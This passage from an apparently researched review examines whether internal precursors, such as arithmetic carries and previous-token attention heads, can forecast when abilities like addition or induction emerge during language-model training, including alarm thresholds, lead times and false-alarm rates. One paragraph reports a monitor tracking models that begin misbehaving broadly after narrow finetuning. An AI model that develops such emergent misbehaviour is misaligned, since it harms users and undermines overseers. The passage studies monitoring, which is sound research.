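By the definitions used for induction heads, the carry is a precursor, and its presence alone would not reliably predict that a network will learn to add. Naidu and colleagues mostly compare separate networks trained with different budgets. Those just below the necessary budget finished training with some carries in place but still could not add, although longer training might have produced the ability.

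The probes' error for many quiet features also rose again in the most capable networks, those with the largest budgets, though it stayed below the error for untrained networks. Naidu and colleagues suggest that these networks represent the same results differently, but did not investigate this. A monitor could register this rise as lost progress even though the network was improving.

### Removing the intermediate results

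To find out whether the networks use these features, Naidu and colleagues removed them. If x is the network's activity at some position, and a probe with weights w and constant b finds the feature there, they replaced x with

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w.

This is the smallest change that makes the probe assign a probability of 50% to each of the two possible values. As a control, they removed random directions in 32 trials. For addition, the table shows the accuracy after removing a random direction minus the accuracy after removing the feature, in percentage points.

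| Feature removed | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 41.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 |
| First operand | 0.0 | 92.7 | 6.4 |

By the same comparison, removing the carry from 16-bit multiplication led to a drop of 20.3 points, while removing the first operand led to a drop of only 0.05. Removing the queue from breadth-first search on graphs with 11 nodes led to a drop of 43.6 points. In the largest-sum task with 64 numbers, removing the sign of the previous number led to a drop of 4.1 points.

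The addition networks depended heavily on the carry. Removing it cut their test accuracy from 100% to 59% at 16 bits, 50% at 32 bits and 25% at 64 bits. The damage probably grew with size partly because an answer counted as correct only if every bit was right, and longer answers have more bits that can be wrong. Loss, which is a continuous score, was about 0.03 without the carry at both 16 and 32 bits and 0.046 at 64 bits, according to the extended version of the paper by Naidu and colleagues.

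The first operand is the bit of the first number that the network needs for its next output. A probe could find it in the 16-bit addition network, but removing it had no effect. The network may still have used the bit, because the method removes only one direction at one layer for each position, and the network could keep another copy or read the bit again from the input. The carry has no such backup in the input, because the network has to calculate it. Removing the first operand destroyed the network's ability to add at 32 bits but did little harm at 64 bits. Naidu and colleagues do not explain this irregular pattern. In their plots, the first operand in addition is also among the loud features, so even its large effect at 32 bits is poor evidence about what happens during the plateau.

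A large drop in accuracy should also be interpreted with caution. Removing a random direction is mostly harmless, but the direction a probe uses for the carry could also contain other information that the network needs.

All the addition networks in the table had already mastered the task. Like Nanda and colleagues' ablations, the results therefore do not show whether networks were already using the carries when they formed during the plateau, or whether the carries helped to end the plateau.

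Repeating the ablation at successive checkpoints would be more informative. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* did this for a language model's internal count of characters, which the model uses to predict line breaks. Removing the directions that contain the count had no effect early in training. Later, as the count took its final form, the same ablation raised the loss by increasing amounts and made the model predict fewer line breaks.

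### What a probe can show

Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may find information left over from earlier processing that later parts of the network never use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a paper on the limits of probes, credits Elazar and colleagues with the standard response, a 2021 method called amnesic probing. According to the paper, this method removes the information that a probe has found and then measures the network's behaviour. It showed that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information to the task. Naidu and colleagues' ablations are a test of this kind.

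The objection matters most when a probe succeeds on examples that the network gets wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong one. The paper treats this as support for the hypothesis that the information was "present but not used".

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to that kind of inference. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability, and the model's internal state identifies it perfectly. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right, so it always chooses A. Whenever the model is wrong, a probe of its internal state finds the right answer. But B's score also shows which answer is right, so the information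 has reached the output without changing the model's choice.

They then compared the two sources of information in a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion weights. The model reads a list that pairs names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and has to recall the task for one name. At the end of training, on trials that the model got wrong, a decoder fitted to the internal state did not detectably outperform one fitted to the scores. The test had only 193 such trials and 20 training examples for each possible answer, so it does not rule out a difference. The result also leaves open the possibility that quiet features are partly used. For example, a carry might already be shifting the network's scores slightly during the plateau.

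Putting information into a network can test whether the later layers are able to use it, which a probe cannot do. Ravulapalli and Chadha took trials that the same Pythia model got wrong and pushed its internal activity towards the correct answer. This corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000, although the model's own accuracy had risen only from about 19% to 26%. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected 12. The later layers could apparently use the right information well before the model could reliably supply it. However, the researchers changed different layers at different checkpoints, and a strong push may favour the correct answer without going through the model's usual mechanism.

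### Choosing what to measure

Both the attention measure and the probes require a researcher to specify the algorithm in advance, and the researcher cannot always infer it from the task's definition. Gopalani and Hu also trained a network to write running totals, where the tenth output is the sum of the first ten inputs. To produce the tenth output, the network attended mainly to the tenth input and its own ninth output, which already contained the sum of the first nine inputs. A measure built from the definition, which suggests attending to all ten inputs, would have given this efficient solution a low score. For a two-layer network that counts how often each number occurs, Gopalani and Hu tracked only the first layer, because only that layer had a consistent pattern they could interpret.

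Naidu and colleagues' probes have the same weakness, since they test for the steps of textbook algorithms. If a probe fails, the network may lack the intermediate result, may represent it in a form that a linear probe cannot extract, or may be solving the problem in another way. Naidu and colleagues suggest that probes or circuit-based measures could give early warning that a model is close to gaining a new ability, but it is unclear what the probes should test for when no algorithm for that ability is known.

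Repeated outputs and near-parallel activations can be measured without such knowledge, and in the moving-window sum both were already declining before the loss dropped. But their form varies between tasks. In the running-total task, the network did not repeat neighbouring outputs, although it still used only a few different tokens. Both also seem to be part of a general early stage of training. In several Pythia models, the average similarity between activations in the last layer rose above 0.9 within the first few training steps. In OLMo-2-7B it was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. This decline in similarity is therefore unlikely to help predict an ability that appears tens of thousands of steps later.

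## Induction heads in language models: the part that forms first

Some of Naidu and colleagues' networks had learned to compute carries but could not yet add. Language models pass through a similar stage early in training, when they have formed only one of the two attention heads needed for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Researchers know what each head does and can measure them separately, so induction is the main test of whether a precursor gives useful warning in a language model.

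### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B and has to predict the next one. The earlier text suggests C, even if the model never saw these tokens together in training. Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of C now carries a mark showing that B came before it.
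2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, B, with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at C matches, so the head attends to C.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the score of C as the next token.

The process normally takes two layers, because a head sets its attention by comparing the content of the current position with that of each earlier position. Until an earlier layer adds the mark, nothing at C's position shows that B came before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary single-layer models never formed induction heads.

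Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of this account in two-layer models in a comment published with that paper. Removing a head raises the loss, and Redwood's researchers measured how much of that increase they could reverse by giving the head an idealised attention pattern instead. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a simple matching rule reversed about 65%, and a rule that also matched the last two tokens reversed another 10%. The account therefore describes the previous-token head nearly completely, but the induction head does more than the three steps above.

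Some models may use a precursor other than a previous-token head. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a mechanism in which the earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the next position. Tracking only previous-token heads could miss induction that forms this way.

### Scoring each part

The previous-token score of a head is the average share of attention that each token gives to the token just before it. The induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, uses a block of L random tokens shown twice:

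(1/L) · Σ A(i, i − L + 1), summed over i = L + 1 to 2L,

where A(i, j) is the attention that position i gives to position j. With L = 50, the token at position 60 also appeared at position 10, so the score counts the attention from position 60 to position 11. Random tokens ensure that the model cannot continue the sequence from memory. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

Researchers usually report the highest score of any head, because few heads specialise in induction. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. This score measures where a head attends but not what it does with the token, so Olsson and colleagues also require that the head's output raises the model's score for the token it attends to. In their larger models,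 a few heads met the attention requirement but lowered that token's score.

The copying advantage is a behavioural measure, defined as the average loss on the first copy of a random sequence minus the average loss on the second. It is measured in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. An advantage of zero means the second copy is no easier to predict than the first. Each additional nat makes the correct token about 2.7 times as probable. Howe uses an advantage of 2 nats, a factor of about 7.4, as the threshold for onset.

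### A sharp change early in training

Olsson and colleagues found that language models develop induction heads suddenly. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights, and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference measures in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to improve predictions. It was below 0.15 nats until roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed during this rise. In the smaller models, the change came earlier, at about 1–3 billion tokens.

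The change was large enough to produce a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Changes in the loss on individual tokens also fitted the mechanism. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads may form at the same time as in-context learning improves because both changes share a cause. For example, the models might have learned at that point to combine heads from different layers, which would help with many abilities besides induction. The larger models also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, so the timing is weaker evidence for them. Olsson and colleagues therefore ran ablations on their small models. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning depended on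 the induction heads.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence of how the ability develops, because it changed the training itself. When a head compares the current token with an earlier position j, it uses a list of numbers from that position called the key, k_j. Olsson and colleagues replaced it with a mixture of two neighbouring keys,

s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1},

and let each head learn its own s between 0 and 1. This builds the previous-token head's work into every head. With the change, a one-layer model developed in-context learning, and a two-layer model developed it earlier than usual. The missing previous-token step was therefore part of what these models had been waiting for. The experiment covered only one- and two-layer models, and easy access to the preceding token may also help with other things.

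### Checkpoints that have the first part but not the second

If the previous-token head forms first, some checkpoints should have it but not induction. Howe looked for them in seven sets of public checkpoints. Five were from Pythia models with 70, 160 or 410 million weights, and the other two were from OLMo and OLMo-2, two generations of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows the checkpoint in each family where the previous-token head was already present.

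| Model family | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copying advantage (nats) | Copying advantage at the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.022 | 9.7 at about 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | Above 2 at 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | Above 2 at 21 billion tokens |

In Pythia, the previous-token score at 1.07 billion tokens was already about ten times its starting level, while the induction score was only 0.019. One checkpoint later, the induction score was 0.93, and the correct token was about 16,000 times as probable in the second copy as in the first. The OLMo result is less clear, because its copying advantage of 0.71 nats already doubled the probability of the correct token. OLMo-2 had no copying advantage at its intermediate checkpoint. Howe fixed the thresholds for the two OLMo families in advance,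 at 0.10 for the previous-token score and 2 nats for copying. Copying did not cross its threshold first in any family.

Howe also compared the precursor with the training loss, using the loss threshold that would have worked best in hindsight. The precursor gave an earlier warning in four of the five Pythia sets. But the loss did better than Howe had predicted and also gave some advance warning.

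Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, measured two of the same Pythia models separately and found the same score of 0.37 at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), rising to 0.95 by step 1,000. The previous-token head was therefore still forming when Howe's survey found it without induction, and it finished forming in the same interval in which induction appeared. The checkpoints show that the previous-token head starts forming before the induction head, but not whether it must be complete before the induction head can start. Before the previous-token head formed, Li could not reliably tell from the weights which head it would be.

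#### Which heads to count

Whether previous-token heads or induction heads appear to form first depends on how researchers summarise the heads. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models with about a billion active weights each and recorded when at least 30 heads showed strong previous-token attention. OLMo 1B reached that threshold at 117 billion tokens, long after three strong induction heads had formed at 23 billion. This does not contradict Howe's result, because a single previous-token head can be enough for induction. But a measure based on this count would detect the precursor far too late to provide a warning.

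The highest previous-token score can also belong to a head that induction doesn't depend on. Li removed the part of the attention calculation that distinguishes left from right, one head at a time. In Pythia-410M, removing it from the head with the highest score raised the loss on an induction task from 0.52 to 2.24. Removing it from other heads with scores above 0.5 made almost no difference. In Llama-3-8B, the head that mattered had the second-highest score. The highest-scoring head was in the first layer, which Li considers too early to supply the induction heads.

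The heads that carry out induction also change during training. Xu compared the induction heads present when the ability first appeared with those in the finished model, and only about a third of the combined set were in both. In OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, the two strongest early induction heads later lost the pattern almost completely. Tracing the finished model's induction heads back through training would therefore miss some of the heads that first produced the ability.

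Induction can also weaken as training continues. In Pythia-70M, the highest induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, which Howe describes as a partial loss of the ability. A monitor that stopped once induction appeared would miss this decline.

### Patching later attention into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether new attention patterns bring out an ability in Pythia by giving a model the patterns it was about to learn. They used models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, with ten training runs of each size that started from different random weights.

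In the main task, the model reads a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and must predict the missing token. Onset was the first checkpoint at which the model ranked the correct token as most probable. It varied widely between seeds but came earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never reached it, while all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million weights. The probability of the correct token stayed very low until onset and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Because probability is a continuous score, the jump is not explained by the choice of a passing threshold.

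For each run, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint at onset and the one just before it. They then carried out the patching in three steps:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded where every head attended.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, forced one head at a time to use its later attention pattern, and noted how much the probability of the correct token rose.
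3. They selected the 16 heads with the largest effects and patched several of them together.

The earlier checkpoint's weights still determined what information the forced heads passed on, and the other layers were unchanged. Even so, patching raised the probability of the correct token to about the later checkpoint's level, and patching more heads had a larger effect. Two of the selected heads had changed from nearly even attention to a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern, and the task needed both. The method also worked for repeating a word from earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

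The earlier checkpoint could therefore already turn the right information into the right answer, but it could not yet attend to the right places. This matches what Gopalani and Hu found in small transformers, where changing the attention during training moved the end of the plateau.

The selection of heads makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Baherwani and colleagues chose heads that raised the probability of the correct token on that prompt, so some improvement was guaranteed. They also left out heads whose attention to the first token had increased everywhere, a pattern that is common in language models and hard to interpret. When they repeated the selection for the copying task in the largest model using different prompts, the chosen sets overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets. In one seed, the overlap was barely higher than random.

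The experiment also does not separate the previous-token head from the induction head, because the researchers patched in both attention patterns together from the later checkpoint. It shows that attention was the last missing part, but not that the previous-token head had to form first or that it led to the induction head. Olsson and colleagues' mixed keys are better evidence for that, because they supplied only the previous-token step, throughout training.

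Li also trained small two-layer models on a task that requires induction, with penalties on the weights that blocked particular ways for a head to represent "one place to the left". Every penalty delayed induction, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9, but none prevented it, because the models built their previous-token heads in another way. Removing the same feature from a finished model can be very damaging, as in Pythia-410M. A circuit's dependence on a feature after training is therefore poor evidence that the ability could not have developed without it. A measure based on where the head attends would still work if the head were built differently, but one based on a particular pattern in the weights might not.

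### Predicting the timing from the training settings

An observer may not need to look inside the network to know roughly when induction will appear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences in each training step, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. They placed the formation point where the induction score first turned upwards, and fitted the number of steps U needed to reach it:

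U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before induction heads form by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. Either change doubles the number of tokens processed per step, so the number of tokens needed grows by 55% and 30% respectively. The formula has no term for model size, because size made no significant difference. The correlation between predicted and observed formation points was 0.986 across a set of models that included Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights. Repeating six of the settings with three seeds each gave very similar timing.

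Even with a correlation this high, the formula can have sizeable errors, because the settings ranged from about 500 to 2 million tokens per step. Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for which the formula gives a formation time of about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found almost no induction at step 512, so the formula is at least 120 steps early by that standard, although part of the difference may come from how each study defines formation.

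Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. When recurrences occupied 10% of positions, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. In ordinary text, more repetition made the induction score rise more steeply without clearly changing when the rise began. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

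These results seem to conflict with those of Baherwani and colleagues, who found large differences between seeds and an advantage for larger models, but the two studies measured different things. The formula predicts when a head begins to show the induction pattern on random tokens. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model first answered one prompt correctly, and this varied even between prompts for the same task. They suggest that separate circuits may determine when a model applies the copying algorithm, and that these can develop at their own pace. On that view, an induction head is only a precursor for many of the tasks that depend on it, and its appearance would not show when a model will succeed at a given task.

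The induction score also gives little early warning of copying itself. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy on repeated random sequences always rose shortly after the score did. Part of this delay arose because accuracy counts only the model's top choice. The average rank of the correct token, which also reflects improvement below the top choice, changed at about the same time as the induction score. Any substantial early warning would have to come from the previous-token head.

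### Why public checkpoints cannot test a forecast

Pythia's public checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000, and induction forms in between. If one run reached onset at step 600 and another at step 900, the checkpoints would not show the difference. A warning at step 512 could therefore have a lead time of anything from a few steps to 488. In OLMo-2, the gap between the two checkpoints in Howe's survey is 20 billion tokens. OLMoE can't be used to measure lead time, because its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has induction heads. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) ran into the same problem with Pythia-14M and retrained the model from scratch, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps.

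More frequent checkpoints from the same models would not be enough. All five Pythia sets in Howe's survey used the same batch and context sizes, and all five changed at about 2.1 billion tokens, so someone who always predicted 2.1 billion would have been right every time without examining any attention heads. To be useful, an internal signal must predict something that can't be predicted from the training settings, such as which of several runs with identical settings will develop induction first. The ten seeds that Baherwani and colleagues used provide repeated runs, but with the same wide gap between checkpoints.

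The public sets also lack runs in which induction was blocked, so researchers cannot use them to measure how often a previous-token head forms in a model that never acquires induction. Howe trained transformers for this purpose, and they include such runs, frequent measurements and many seeds at the same settings.

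## Forecasting when induction will appear in a training run

Howe trained 118 small language models on one consumer graphics card and measured them at short, regular intervals to forecast when induction would appear in individual runs.

### What a scored forecast needs

A scored forecast needs a fixed definition of onset, a lead time, a count of false alarms on capability-blocked runs, and a range of steps with a stated probability, such as 90%. For onset, Howe requires the copying advantage to be at least 2 nats for two measurements in a row. The forecast's coverage is the share of new runs in which onset falls inside the range. Coverage means little without the width of the range, because a very wide range can contain the onset every time.

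When choosing an alarm threshold, Howe allows a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and requires at least five runs without the capability in both the fitting set and the test set. Howe also requires the whole rule to be fixed before the test runs exist. Howe recorded each rule with a time stamp in a public code repository, though not with an independent registry.

A monitor can detect a change reliably but give almost no advance notice of it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks models that start to misbehave broadly after training on narrow data. In 24 runs, both the predicted and the observed rate of misbehaviour crossed 6%. The alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour in 16 of these runs, earlier in 4 and later in 4, so the median lead time was zero. None of the 12 runs that stayed benign set off an alarm.

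### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe's main experiment used an artificial language in which each token sets the probabilities of the next one, and some passages repeat later in the same context. The distance between a passage and its repeat varied, because an earlier, more regular layout had let networks use position as a shortcut. The 30 two-layer transformers trained on this language with the same settings reached onset between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to batch size and context size would predict the same onset step for all 30.

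The alarm goes off when a first-layer head reaches a previous-token score of 0.10. Across runs, the alarms came in almost the same order as the onsets of induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The median lead time from alarm to onset was 975 steps, about 15% of the run, and the lead time in every run was between 825 and 1,125 steps.

For comparison, Howe chose the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but the loss crossed it a median of only 50 steps before onset, and in one case 25 steps after. A falling loss therefore showed which runs were ahead only once the change was under way. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone, which would have hidden this difference, and reports the planned comparison as a failure.

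The copying advantage itself rises slightly before its sudden jump. In this language, that early rise had a rank correlation of −0.03 with onset, so it did not help predict the timing.

Howe used 15 of the runs to turn the alarm into a forecast range. The point forecast is the alarm step plus 975. Howe measured how far this forecast missed in each calibration run, then made the range wide enough to cover the required share of misses. With 15 runs and a target of 90%, the standard calculation uses the largest miss. The resulting range was 300 steps wide and contained the onset in all 15 of the other runs. The onsets were spread over 1,750 steps, so the alarm narrowed the uncertainty to about a sixth of that.

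All 30 runs already existed when Howe built the range, so this first success was not a blind test. The differences in onset between seeds were also modest. The latest onset came at 1.31 times the step of the earliest, barely above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set for the experiment to be informative.

### Two blind tests

For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule that onset would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm before training new models under new conditions. The first test used wider networks and a language with less repetition. All 10 onsets fell inside the range, with a median lead of 1,012 steps. The second test used the original network and a language with different token-to-token probabilities. Nine of 10 onsets fell inside the range, matching the 90% coverage expected of it. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each had only three blocked runs.

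Howe had thought the fixed delay was the part of the rule most likely to fail. A later experiment showed that the delay held because neither change had much effect on the overall pace of learning.

### When the precursor is useful by itself

The original experiment also included 15 capability-blocked runs. Ten used the same language without repetition, and five used one-layer networks. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

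In the runs without repetition, the highest previous-token score was between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the threshold. Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form anyway and cause false alarms. It did not form because the current token alone determines the probabilities of the next one in this language, so a previous-token head is useful only for induction. The absence of false alarms was therefore partly due to the choice of language.

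Howe then built a second language, in which the previous token helps to determine what follows the current one, so a previous-token head lowers the loss whether or not anything repeats. With repetition removed, none of the 10 blocked runs could develop induction, yet all of them set off the alarm, between steps 650 and 4,400. Ordinary text resembles this language more than the first, since the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone. An alarm based only on the previous-token head would therefore probably misfire in real language models too.

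The fix is to require both a previous-token score above the threshold and the first small rise in the copying advantage at the same measurement. Howe specified this combination before training the runs. It gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and put the 10 normal runs in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The copying signal wasn't reliable alone either, as it had briefly misfired in two of ten runs.

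The combined alarm depends more on behaviour than the original one. When the previous-token head forms early for reasons unrelated to induction, the alarm can't go off until the behavioural signal appears, so that signal probably sets the alarm's timing in many runs. In those runs, the warning comes after behaviour has begun to change, but while it is still far below the threshold for onset.

Across all the experiments, the appropriate alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 9%, at which 33 runs would still pass without an alarm about 4% of the time. For the second language alone, with 10 blocked runs, the same reasoning allows a rate of about 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 blocked runs without an alarm, and even then the result would apply only to the ways of blocking induction that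 the researcher tested.

### A proportional rule

The fixed delay no longer predicted onset once Howe changed how fast the networks learned. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and onset 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of 975 steps would grow to more than 2,200, far outside the frozen range.

Howe then looked for a pattern that held across 80 runs, covering both kinds of language and every setting tried so far. The alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to onset. In half the runs it came between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the extremes were 73.9% and 89.8%. Inverting the median gives the rule

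onset ≈ 1.19 × alarm step,

with a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,000 forecasts onset near step 5,950, between 5,550 and 6,800. If everything happened at half the speed and the alarm came at step 10,000, the forecast would be about 11,900, between 11,100 and 13,600.

Howe found this rule by examining finished runs, so it needed its own blind test. He fixed the range before training five new networks at a learning rate he had not used before. All five onsets fell within the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step.

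The proportional range is much less precise than the fixed one. For an alarm at step 5,000, it is 1,250 steps wide instead of 300. Its upper end is 1.23 times its lower end, while the onsets of the 30 original runs differed by a factor of only 1.31, so for runs with familiar settings the range adds little to knowing when such runs usually change. It is more useful when the settings are new and nobody knows how long induction will take.

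The 84% figure also depends on the choice of alarm. A run would cross a higher threshold later, and the 80 runs already mix two alarms, since those in the second language used the combined one. Howe has no tested explanation for why the proportion is so stable. He hypothesizes that induction competes with other learnable patterns for influence over the weights, so that every stage of a slower run lengthens by a similar factor.

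### Dong's theory of a rare joint event

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, also forecasts induction from the previous-token head, but bases the forecast on a theory of why abilities appear suddenly. The theory holds that the last parts of a circuit have to fall into place together in one chance event, and that having all but one of them is worth nothing. It borrows its mathematics from the formation of crystals:

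J = N · ν · σ(c) · e^(−βK) − D.

J is the rate at which the circuit forms. N is the number of attention heads still available to form it, and ν is the effective rate of attempts during training. σ(c) is the strength of the incentive in the data, where c is the share of the data that rewards the ability. It is zero when c is below a minimum. K is the number of parts that must come together, β is the penalty for each part, and D is the rate at which partly formed circuits break down.

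The exponential comes from multiplying probabilities. If each of K parts independently has probability p of being in place at a given attempt, all K are in place together with probability p^K, which equals e^(−βK) with β = −ln p. With p = 0.1, three parts are all in place in one attempt out of a thousand on average, and adding a fourth makes the expected wait ten times as long.

#### Evidence from small networks

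Dong tested the theory on a version of sparse parity, where an incomplete set of bits gives no help. Some networks first learned a smaller parity, so they started with part of the circuit built. The wait then depended mainly on how many parts were missing. With three missing, the median was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. These medians are close, but each comes from only 8 to 16 runs, and each confidence interval covers at least the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of total circuit size, but not a moderate one.

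A second set of experiments measured how much the wait varied over 60 seeds per setting. On the easier settings it varied little, with a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. On the hardest settings it was close to memoryless, meaning that how long a network had already trained barely affected how much longer it would take. In the memoryless cases, doubling the number of heads cut the wait by more than half, as one would expect if the heads were searching in parallel. Where the wait varied little, the number of heads made almost no difference.

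Barak and colleagues found no sign of random search in their parity experiments, and Dong suggests that the two sets of results come from different conditions. Progress is steady when the gradient signal is strong enough to accumulate, but depends on chance when noise dominates. This seems a sensible way to reconcile the results, and it means that the rare joint event does not describe how circuits form in general.

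Dong also withdrew part of the evidence. In an earlier task, networks had to add the last K tokens, but a check showed that when K was 3 or more they used a shortcut with only two parts. The wait therefore stopped growing with K, and the estimate of how much each part adds to the wait was invalid. The remaining direct measurements cover two to four parts, a range in which an exponential curve fits no better than a straight line.

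#### Evidence from ablation

In trained Pythia models, the main evidence for the theory comes from removing attention heads. Dong examined seven abilities, including copying, subject–verb agreement and identifying the indirect object of a sentence, in models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. In 32 combinations of model, checkpoint and ability, at least two heads were individually necessary. If each of K parts contributed equally, removing one should leave 1 − 1/K of the ability, or 50–83% for these circuits. Removing one head left a median of 17%, and all 32 results were below the equal-share prediction. Removing a random head outside the circuit left 100%.

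This result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Dong counts a head as a part only if removing it destroys the ability, so the selection partly guarantees a large drop. More importantly, as Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a finished circuit does not show how it developed. Suppose a circuit's output is the product of three strengths that each rise slowly from 0 to 1. Setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero, just as it would if all three had appeared by chance in a single step.

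### Dating induction in Pythia

In five Pythia models, Dong found that the induction score reached 0.5 at about 1.241 times the training step at which the previous-token score did. Dong then used this ratio, unchanged, to predict the onset of induction in six other Pythia models, five of them trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed. All six predictions were within 25% of the measured onset, with a median error of 5%. OLMo-1B, from a different family, had a ratio of 1.244. Forecasts based on the previous-token head were far more accurate than those based on 200 randomly chosen heads, which had a typical error of 42.5%.

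The checkpoints may be too far apart for this to show much. In the Pythia models that Howe and Li measured, both scores pass 0.5 between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. Interpolating between those checkpoints on a logarithmic scale, as Dong does, puts the crossings at about steps 595 and 729. Their ratio, 1.23, is close to the constant in the forecast, but it comes from only two checkpoints, with no measurements between them.

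The same spacing affects the lead time, because an observer could calculate the previous-token head's crossing only after seeing the step-1,000 checkpoint, when induction is already present. Dong also tried predicting from the previous-token score at step 512 alone, which does give advance notice. All six predictions were again within 25%, with a median error of 12.8%. But predicting the same step for every Pythia model might have worked as well, since those in Howe's survey all changed in the same interval.

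The ratio of 1.241 also doesn't confirm Howe's 1.19. Howe's alarm goes off at a previous-token score of 0.10, which a growing head reaches sooner than 0.5. Other things being equal, his ratio should therefore be larger, but it is smaller. The relation between precursor and onset evidently isn't universal, so anyone using it would have to measure it again for a new kind of model.

#### A precursor that kept growing

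Another of Dong's experiments shows how a forecast from the precursor could fail on ordinary text. Dong continued training a 70-million-weight Pythia model on plain text and then, at a chosen step, added passages of repeated tokens. Induction appeared in none of the 12 runs where these passages made up 26% of the data or less, but in four of the five runs where they made up 28%.

With a larger share of repeated passages, induction appeared after about 500 steps when the passages were present from the start. When they were introduced after 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text, it took about 1,100 steps from their introduction. When they were introduced after 3,600 steps, induction did not appear within another 4,400 steps. Throughout the plain-text training, the previous-token head had kept growing and the validation loss had kept falling, so someone watching either would have had no reason to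 suspect that the model was losing the capacity to learn induction.

Dong attributes the loss to heads becoming committed to other attention patterns. Resetting only the weights that determine where heads attend let induction form in all six runs. Resetting the weights that determine what heads pass on did not help in any of them. In terms of the rate equation, the number of free heads, N, had fallen too low. A monitor that tracked only the precursor would miss this, because it would not measure whether the network can still build the rest of the circuit.

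### Steady growth or a rare joint event

In the rival account, all the parts of a circuit grow steadily, and the ability appears suddenly because it depends on their product. If three parts are each at half strength, their product is 0.125, and at 90% strength it is 0.73. Training also strengthens each part faster as the others improve, so growth speeds up towards the end, as in the idealised parity network whose plateau can be calculated exactly.

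*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this account during training. It used a small two-layer transformer that reads labelled examples and has to give the right label when one of them recurs. The network first learned to choose evenly between the two labels in its context, stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time, and then improved suddenly. The experimenters clamped parts of the circuit, fixing their outputs to the correct values from the first training step, while the network learned the rest.

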